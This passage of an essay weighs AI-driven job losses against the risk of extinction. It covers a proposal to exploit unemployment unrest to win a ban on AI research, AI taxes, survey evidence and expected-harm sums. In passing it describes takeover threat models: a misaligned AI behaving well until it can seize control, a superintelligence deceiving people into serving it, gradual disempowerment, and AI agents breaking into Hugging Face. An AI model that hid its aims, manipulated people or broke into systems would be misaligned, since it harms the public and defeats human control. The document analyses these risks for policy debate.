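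A protest that would have succeeded earlier could fail once AI has replaced the soldiers and police who might refuse to act against protesters. People may therefore have the best chance of resisting before automation has gone very far, when most of them still have jobs and so have less reason to protest.

### Using unrest to win a ban

Sterri and Skjelbred want to turn anger about job losses into support for a lasting ban on research into advanced AI. They build on a proposal by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne to use AI accidents as warnings that build support for such a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred object that a small accident may look like a fault that engineers can fix, while a very large one could come too late. There may also be no warning if a misaligned AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to take control. They argue that job losses are more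 likely to happen and harder to dismiss.

In their plan, companies would first automate work rapidly, or workers would at least come to expect it. AI safety campaigners would then join labour unions and threatened businesses in demanding that governments freeze AI at a level that no longer endangers jobs. The freeze would also protect people from more dangerous systems, whether or not they were worried about extinction. It could be temporary, to allow time for alignment research.

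Income support, taxes on AI and job protection would all reduce the anger that the plan depends on, so Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that campaigners might oppose these policies in the short run. They write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion". They admit that this is ethically dubious, but consider it less objectionable than allowing accidents, because society generally accepts automation as a way for companies to become more productive.

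The plan also takes a gamble with catastrophic risk, which some invented numbers make clearer. Suppose the risk is 10% without unrest. If unrest leads to an effective ban, the risk falls to 2%, and if it doesn't, the resulting instability raises the risk to 12%. With a 20% chance of a ban, the overall risk is

0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 12% = 10%,

so the unrest makes no difference. With a 10% chance of a ban, the risk rises to 11%, and with a 30% chance it falls to 9%. Whether the plan helps therefore depends on how likely a ban is, and Sterri and Skjelbred don't estimate this.

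The chance is probably low, because workers who fear for their jobs can protect them without stopping AI research. The screenwriters, for instance, demanded rules on how studios could use AI. A programmers' union might accept a guarantee against layoffs and not object further to the company's research. Sterri and Skjelbred recognise that a ban on using AI would not prevent research into more powerful systems, but they don't show that workers would insist on banning the research too.

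Another problem is that dangerous AI could arrive before mass unemployment. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors will keep paying for more powerful systems only if earlier ones make money, which requires companies to use them. But coding agents already have many customers, and the number of software developers has kept growing. AI may be profitable without causing mass job losses. A company can also use its best models for research before it sells them.

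Campaigners who had encouraged automation would also struggle to lead a protest against it. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that some campaigners speed up automation while others organise the workers it harms. They acknowledge that the plan might defeat itself if the public found out about it, which could happen because they published it in an academic journal.

### Does worry about jobs become support for safety rules?

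The plan works only if people who fear for their jobs turn against AI. *What is Work For?* (2026), by Julian Jacobs of Oxford and Google DeepMind, gives some idea of whether they do. It describes a DeepMind-supported survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India.

People who thought AI was likely to replace them were, if anything, less pessimistic about its effect on their country's politics, probably because many of them were enthusiastic about AI. This held in seven of nine broad groups of occupations. Among people who valued their jobs mainly for status and expected AI to replace them, 54% thought it would improve the availability of work in their industry, compared with 23% of those who worked mainly for the money.

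Expecting AI to harm one's whole industry was a better sign of hostility than expecting to lose one's own job. People who thought AI would damage jobs in their industry were much more negative about its political effects, and those in Britain were more likely to believe the political and economic system was "rigged". But Jacobs found no clear link between expecting to lose one's own job and intending to vote for a right-wing or populist party.

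These are correlations from a single survey, and Jacobs stresses that he can't tell what causes what. People who already distrust politicians may expect the worst from AI. None of his five political measures concerned extinction or safety rules, so the survey can't show whether anger about jobs would become support for restraining AI. The survey does suggest that a programmer's private fear of replacement matters less politically than a widespread belief that AI is ruining the profession.

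The clearest moves towards restraint in 2026 had causes other than job losses. US lawmakers called for new rules in September after warnings of extinction, and OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. The pause supports the idea of learning from accidents, which Sterri and Skjelbred consider unreliable, but it also shows the idea's limits, because it was brief and covered only part of one company's work.

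### What each policy would change

A policy can protect workers' incomes without making AI any safer, and the reverse is also possible. The main proposals differ in what they change:

| Policy | People whose work AI takes over | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Income support and retraining | Replaces some income and may lead to new work | May prevent unrest, but doesn't make AI safer |
| Tax on AI use | Can pay for income support | Little effect unless it slows development |
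| Limits on dismissal | Protects existing staff better than applicants | Little direct effect |
| Keeping some posts human | Saves relatively few jobs | Keeps people who can spot faults or refuse orders |
| Safety testing and containment | No direct help | Reduces misuse and loss of control |
| Slowing automated AI research | Gives people more time to adapt | Gives developers more time to make AI safe |

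### Income support and taxes on AI

Income support would address the most obvious harm from job loss and might prevent some of the instability in Kasirzadeh's scenario. But it may not prevent a political backlash. Jacobs cites earlier research in which welfare payments failed to stop workers threatened by automation from turning to populist parties. One explanation is that people want more from work than money. In his survey, 20% said they would keep their job even if offered a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary, and the share was similar among people with low and high incomes. However, most would have accepted a full replacement of their salary, so money would make up for much of the loss.

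Retraining could help with status and purpose as well as income, if suitable jobs exist. The calmer parishes near manufacturing towns are an encouraging precedent. But people may not want to spend two years learning a job they expect AI to take over next, a problem Sterri and Skjelbred call *anticipatory helplessness*.

Large-scale support also needs a source of money other than wages. *Position*, the proposal for a tax on AI use, gives a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on work can raise, as a share of the economy:

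*(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))*

Here *α* is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, and *ε* is how strongly the amount of taxable work responds to tax. If *ε* is 1 and capital receives 40% of income, taxes on work can raise at most 37.5% of the economy. The maximum falls to about 17% if capital receives 80%, and approaches zero as workers' share disappears, which is also when people would need the most support.

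The proposed replacement is a *token tax*. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write, and AI companies already charge for them. A 10% tax on $1 of tokens would raise $0.10 for the government of the country where the customer used them. Data centre operators would help check how many tokens each AI company had sold. Countries without AI companies of their own could then tax AI too.

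But the tax would do little to discourage companies from replacing people. It would apply only to final customers, so a bank that used AI to do its programmers' work would apparently pay nothing. This fits poorly with a common argument for such taxes, that employers pay tax on human workers but not on AI. The exemption is deliberate, because the tax is meant to raise money without discouraging AI development. The paper rates the token tax as a low risk to innovation and a tax on computing operations as a high one. Someone who wanted to slow AI down might prefer the tax on computing for that reason.

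Either tax could also give governments a stake in AI's growth. If a state paid for pensions and basic incomes with money from AI companies, any slowdown would leave it with less to spend. That could make ministers reluctant to pause AI even when they had good evidence of danger. A government could reduce this conflict by saving the revenue during good years, as Norway does with its oil money.

### Protecting jobs and keeping people in charge

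A law limiting dismissals might require a manager to confirm any dismissal that software recommends. This would protect workers from careless or biased decisions, but the manager could still replace ten programmers with AI agents. A stricter law might forbid employers to dismiss people because AI can do their work.

Even the stricter law wouldn't address much of what has happened to programmers so far, because the clearest effect has been on hiring, not dismissals. A ban on dismissals wouldn't help graduates who can't get hired, and it might make employers more cautious about hiring them. The ban also wouldn't slow automated AI research.

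Requiring humans in particular jobs would save fewer jobs but could do more for safety. The law might require a bank to employ engineers who can repair its payment system without AI, and an AI company to let independent staff examine how it trains its models. These people would need enough time and skill to understand the systems they work on. If they merely approved whatever an AI recommended, they would still be employed but humans would have no control over those systems.

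### Safer AI could replace more people

Safety testing and containment deal directly with hacking, misuse and misalignment. Tests can reveal that a model is capable of breaking into a well-protected network, and containment can stop it from reaching the internet during those tests. Neither protects programmers' jobs, since a company can restrict a model's hacking abilities and still sell its ability to write code, as OpenAI did with Astra.

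Safety research may even speed up job losses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give the answers people prefer. Sterri and Skjelbred note that such methods have arguably been crucial to making AI useful enough to sell. Employers will hand over more work to an AI that reliably does what it is told, so progress on alignment could both reduce the risk of extinction and increase job losses.

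Safety research can still be a good idea, but a government that relied on it alone would have to decide how displaced workers were going to live.

### What slowing research would achieve

Slowing automated AI research comes closest to helping with both problems. Suppose AI displaces 300,000 programmers, and other occupations can absorb 50,000 of them a year. If the displacement takes two years, 200,000 are still looking for work at the end. If it takes six, all of them can find new jobs, and safety researchers gain four years to study the systems before companies depend on them.

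The benefit of a research pause for workers would take time to appear and might be smaller than this. Companies haven't yet made full use of the models they can already buy, so AI could keep displacing people during the pause. A two-week pause like OpenAI's would make almost no difference to employment. Several countries would probably have to agree to a longer one, because otherwise research might move to wherever the rules were weakest.

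Slowing only the use of AI could backfire. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that investors might keep funding research during a ban on deployment and press to end the ban as the systems improved. If the ban then collapsed, companies would suddenly release very capable models that nobody had tried out gradually in the real world. Workers would face years of postponed automation all at once, while governments had to deal with the new dangers.

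A slowdown in research avoids that build-up, but it conflicts with the plan to use unrest. People who have six years to find new work are less likely to join a mass movement than people who all lose their jobs within two years. Sterri and Skjelbred would accept faster automation now in the hope of winning a ban later, but a government that can already slow research doesn't need to take that risk.

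For sudden dangers, Kasirzadeh recommends central, international monitoring of the most advanced AI, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons. For harms that build up slowly, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one part of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks that could spread from bank to bank. An employment agency in such a network might notice that companies had stopped training junior engineers, while a security agency noticed that attacks on power grids were increasing. Neither trend might seem alarming by itself, but together they could mean that the country was losing the people it would need to restore power.

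## How much weight job losses deserve beside the risk of catastrophe

A government that can staff and fund only one new AI programme might have to choose between supporting displaced workers and testing dangerous systems. The choice depends on how bad each outcome would be, how likely it is and whether people could recover from it. It also depends on whether job losses make a catastrophe more likely, because helping workers might then reduce both harms.

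### Severity, probability and reversibility

The first argument for treating job loss as the lesser problem is that it is less severe. A programmer who loses her job may never earn as much again, but she can look for other work, whereas extinction would kill her and everyone else, leaving no one to rebuild. Habryka, who thinks the existential danger comes from AI that takes property by force, holds a view of this kind.

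Governments also have long experience of unemployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, notes that earlier waves of automation caused serious hardship while workers changed jobs, but that many of them later saw strong wage growth. No government has experience of regaining control from a superintelligent machine. Such a machine could also kill everyone during full employment, as in the paperclip story.

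The probabilities are harder to compare. Economists disagree about how likely mass displacement is, partly because they assume different things about whether AI will eventually do nearly all work more cheaply than people. Estimates of extinction risk are no firmer. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* that the median answer in a frequently cited survey of machine-learning researchers was a 5% chance that human-level AI could lead to outcomes such as extinction.

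| | Fewer programming jobs | Mass displacement | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Lost income and careers, so far mostly for beginners | Poverty for people without savings or support, possibly many deaths | Everyone dies |
| Probability | Already happening to beginners, though AI's share is uncertain | Disputed | Disputed |
| Can people recover? | Usually, by finding other work | Perhaps, while they still have political power | No |

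The reasons to worry less about job loss apply mainly when the losses are limited. Programmers can move to other occupations only if those occupations still need people, and unemployment benefits depend heavily on taxes from people who still work. Even ordinary remedies are uncertain. Bengio and colleagues report that studies of retraining have had mixed results. Anyone who calls job loss the lesser problem therefore has to say how many lost jobs they mean.

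### Present harms and speculative ones

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. They named inequality and the power that AI gives to governments and companies, but not job loss itself. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, include AI's effect on workers among the existing problems that deserve priority. They consider extinction by a rogue AI possible but extremely unlikely.

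Narayanan also argues that AI won't replace software engineers, so someone can think AI's present harms matter more than the risk of extinction without expecting programmers to lose their jobs.

This argument depends on job loss being more certain than it is. Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no effect of AI on overall employment, and the clearest losses so far are among beginners. Mass displacement is still a forecast, so people who dismiss extinction as speculative can't treat job losses on that scale as established.

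Extinction also looks less remote than it did in 2023. Lazar and colleagues thought that most people who signed the statement believed runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance nobody could foresee. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues expected that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody slowed development. They may be wrong, but the argument for dealing with extinction risk later was stronger when few forecasters expected such systems so soon.

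The best answer to the charge of speculation comes from risk management. The philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Managers had overruled engineers who warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail. NASA's managers claimed to aim for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per launch, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

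Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could wipe out humanity. Someone who is 99% sure that AI won't cause extinction still leaves a 1% chance that it will, which is 100,000 times that limit. Price thinks governments should deal with present harms as well as this risk, since the same institutions will have to regulate both.

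### Job loss as a route to catastrophe

Whittlestone, Grace, and Kulveit and colleagues give weight to job losses for another reason. They think people who lose their economic value might also lose control of their future. On this view, the hardship of unemployment is only part of the harm, so even a government that considers extinction more important can't ignore jobs.

Richards and colleagues are sceptical about extinction, but their argument implies that mass automation would come first. They point out that AI relies on people to mine metals, run power stations, and build chips and data centres, so a superintelligent AI would have reason to keep people alive until machines could do all of this. They therefore see each major step towards a fully automated economy as a chance for people to intervene. Such an economy would need hardly any human workers, so if they are right, mass job losses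 would precede extinction and give plenty of warning.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, doubt that an AI would have to wait that long. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets and persuade or deceive people into helping it. People deceived into building power stations for an AI would still have jobs. Richards and colleagues would train people to recognise manipulation, as companies now train staff to recognise fraudulent emails, but this is much less reassuring if the manipulator is far more intelligent than its targets.

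A central question is whether a dangerous AI would need an automated economy before it could cause human extinction. If so, job displacement is one of the steps towards extinction. Otherwise, extinction could come before displacement, and work on employment would not reduce that danger.

Even if job losses are one of the steps towards catastrophe, preventing them may not be the best way to avoid it. A country could instead keep people in a few crucial posts or stop companies from building the most dangerous systems.

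### An expected-harm calculation

Multiplying the number of deaths an event would cause by its probability gives the *expected* number of deaths, which allows a rough comparison of risks. For a world of 8 billion people with a 1% chance of extinction, it is

8 billion × 0.01 = 80 million.

Suppose that mass displacement raised the chance of extinction from 1% to 1.1%, an increase of 0.1 percentage points. That increase alone would add

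8 billion × 0.001 = 8 million

expected deaths, even if unemployment itself never killed anyone. All of these numbers are invented, and the result depends entirely on the size of the causal link:

| Effect of displacement on the chance of extinction | Change in expected deaths |
|---|---:|
| +1 percentage point | +80 million |
| +0.1 points | +8 million |
| +0.01 points | +800,000 |
| None | 0 |
| −0.1 points | −8 million |

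The effect could be negative if angry workers persuaded governments to restrain AI companies. So even the direction of the link is uncertain.

The size of the link also affects which policy does more good. Suppose income support would remove half of the risk that displacement adds, while an equally expensive safety-testing programme would cut the original 1% risk by a tenth. If displacement adds 0.1 points, income support prevents 4 million expected deaths and safety testing prevents 8 million. If displacement adds 0.5 points, income support prevents 20 million and is the better choice.

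Nobody has measured how much job losses add to the risk of catastrophe. Caprettini and Voth could estimate the effect of threshing machines because they had records of thousands of parishes. No such records exist for mass displacement by AI or for extinction. Critch's 50% estimate covers gradual loss of control as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the danger comes from lost work.

### What the calculation leaves out

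The sum counts only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Suppose the total loss, including those generations, would be 800 billion lives. The 1% risk then amounts to an expected loss of 8 billion lives, and the extra 0.1 points to 800 million. Both figures are a hundred times larger than before, but the extra risk is still a tenth of the original. Counting future generations therefore makes job loss matter more to whatever extent it causes extinction, but less, by comparison, as a hardship that might end within a few decades. Philosophers disagree about whether people who will never exist should count at all.

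The sum also leaves out harm that doesn't kill. Suppose mass displacement made life a fifth worse for a billion people for ten years. If we treat this as losing a fifth of each year, the total is

1 billion × 10 × 0.2 = 2 billion years.

If each death means 40 lost years of life, 80 million expected deaths mean 3.2 billion lost years. The hardship would then weigh more than half as much as the whole risk of extinction, even if it had no effect on that risk. For a million programmers, the same hardship would amount to 2 million years, equivalent to 50,000 deaths. The case for giving job loss great weight in its own right therefore depends on it spreading far beyond software.

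Finally, some people distrust multiplying an enormous harm by a small, uncertain probability. Richards and colleagues compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because being wrong might mean eternal damnation. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, even the smallest chance of it outweighs every other problem. They note that a large asteroid could also end civilisation, yet governments spend little on preventing a strike because it is unlikely.

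The sum above uses 8 billion deaths, not an infinite loss, so the strict form of this objection doesn't apply. A milder form still does, because anyone could demand attention by inventing a terrible enough disaster. Price accepts that this is a problem in general and would rely on experts to deal with it. He argues that it doesn't arise for AI, because the probabilities people have put forward are "very far from tiny".

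His answer works better for extinction in general than for the part that job loss might play in it. The survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite asked researchers about extinction, but not about how far unemployment would make it more likely. An increase of 0.1 percentage points is 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times Price's limit. By his rule, governments should investigate the link even if they think the increase will probably be much smaller, but the rule doesn't specify how much they should spend on it.

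### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object to the attention that extinction gets, whatever its probability. Richards and colleagues explain that this focus could do harm because governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers can't study every danger, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. A rule designed for a future superintelligence may also do little for a worker whose employer is replacing her now.

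Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from critics' statements in the press. It attributes four effects to talk of extinction:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate while arguing for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians concentrate on laws about AI that doesn't exist yet.

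The argument then assumes that these effects draw attention away from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any of this. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than warnings of extinction do. Executives in other industries have also had power over policy, and those in tobacco and energy used it to play down risks, not exaggerate them. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws against deepfakes (fake images and recordings of people) but vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement.

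Their conclusion is fairly cautious and accepts that there may be some trade-offs, because work on biased data, for example, might do nothing about extinction. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's six co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so the paper doesn't come from neutral observers. Its examples also date from 2024 or earlier, before warnings of extinction led a growing number of US lawmakers to call for regulation.

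Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, tested the effect on individuals in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Some read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

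The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Participants in the first experiment also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harms. Those ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms.

Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, though one result did point towards it. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, and that many tests would produce three or four apparent effects by chance even if none were real. After they adjusted for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold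 for significance. It also did not reappear in the third and largest experiment, where the rating rose by a negligible 0.11 points. Job losses were among the harms that worried participants most, along with bias and misinformation, even after they had read about extinction.

This is good evidence of how a few headlines affect people's opinions. But participants could rate everything as serious, whereas a minister with time for only one bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

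The evidence on institutions is much weaker. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines which found that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes, but this doesn't show that newspapers printed fewer stories about jobs as a result. Swoboda and colleagues cite data in which Google searches related to AI ethics held steady or increased as concern about extinction grew, and organisations working on present harms continued to receive funding. That rules out a collapse in attention to present harms but not distraction from them, because interest in everything to do with AI was rising and present harms might otherwise have received even more of it.

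Britain's House of Lords said that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords listed cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation among the near-term risks, and accepted that catastrophe was less likely but possible.

### Does talk of jobs distract from extinction?

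Concern about jobs could also distract from the risk of extinction. At the Senate hearing in 2023, Blumenthal replaced extinction with the more familiar worry about jobs before the two could compete for attention.

One hearing is weak evidence, and there is much less research on this question than on its opposite. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could help to answer it, since some participants saw headlines about immediate harms, but they report in detail only the effects of the headlines about extinction. Participants already considered existential risks less likely than immediate ones. Jobs may therefore dominate public discussion simply because people find job loss more believable than catastrophe.

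A more practical danger is that a government might protect jobs to satisfy public demand for action on AI, then lose interest in safety. But lawmakers who become interested in AI because of jobs may go on to ask about its other dangers. By October 2026, members of the New York City Council were asking companies directly about the worst case, so years of public concern about jobs had not stopped lawmakers from raising extinction.

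### How official documents classify job loss

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They class loss of control as a malfunction, because the AI does something its developers did not intend. They class effects on the labour market as a systemic risk, meaning one that results from the widespread use of capable AI across society. These effects can occur even when the AI works as its buyer intended, for example by replacing a programmer.

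The remedies therefore differ. Bengio and colleagues describe guarding against loss of control through work on the systems themselves, such as better training, monitoring a model's written reasoning and limiting its permissions. For workers, they discuss slower deployment, AI designed to assist people, and better data on hiring and wages. A safety fix can make a faulty model behave as intended, but job losses and productivity gains often come from the same use of AI, so preventing the losses may mean giving up the gains.

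Bengio and colleagues' chapter on labour markets covers wages, employment and inequality, and doesn't present job loss as a route to losing control of AI. They come closer when they discuss human autonomy, reporting that some researchers think people who rely on AI may lose the judgement they need to supervise it. But they call such effects on society as a whole "highly speculative". They also judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that AI could not yet cause a loss of control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but a break-in that a company can contain is very different from an AI that nobody can bring back under control.

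The European Union's rules use "systemic risk" in another sense, for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) says the EU's code of practice for such models lists four systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Bengio and colleagues count job loss as a systemic risk, but it is not on the EU's list. A company could thoroughly examine all four risks without estimating how many people its model will put out of work.

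Chin also mentions features that guide which risks are selected for the code, including significant impact, speed, harm that spreads from one area to another and harm that people can't reverse. Mass displacement could have a significant impact and spread through the economy. People in this debate disagree about whether it is fast and irreversible, so an official who found Kulveit and colleagues convincing would have grounds to propose adding displacement to the code.

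The leading companies' safety frameworks set out how they will manage risks as their models improve, and Chin reports that the companies generally test for particular dangerous capabilities. The areas of consensus at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, are weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. Programming skill can therefore matter a great deal under these frameworks, but for reasons unrelated to programmers' jobs. OpenAI had to add safeguards to Astra because the model could break into well-protected systems, and Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for models that automate AI research. None of the consensus areas would require a company to delay a model because it could replace a bank's programmers.

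Chin's own classification connects job loss to catastrophe most directly. He identifies a hazard, an event and a consequence for each of six catastrophic risks. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is that "AI displaces human labour", and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. His flowchart runs from widespread use of AI to people being unable to afford what they need to survive.

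This affects who would have to act. Chin places most of the protection against a sudden takeover early on, when developers could stop before their systems became too dangerous. He thinks stopping early would be difficult in a gradual loss of control, because the capabilities that displace workers are the ones customers want. Most of the protection would come later, from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. Income support, which Bengio and colleagues would count as help with a labour-market problem, would then also be a safety measure, and labour ministries would share responsibility for preventing a catastrophe.

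Chin's classification doesn't provide new evidence that the danger is real. He bases the flowchart on the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* and assigns no probabilities to its steps. His historical parallel is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off American shares in less than half an hour. The crash shows that a system can come to depend on machines over years and then fail within minutes. But share prices rebounded almost at once, and it had nothing to do with traders losing their jobs.
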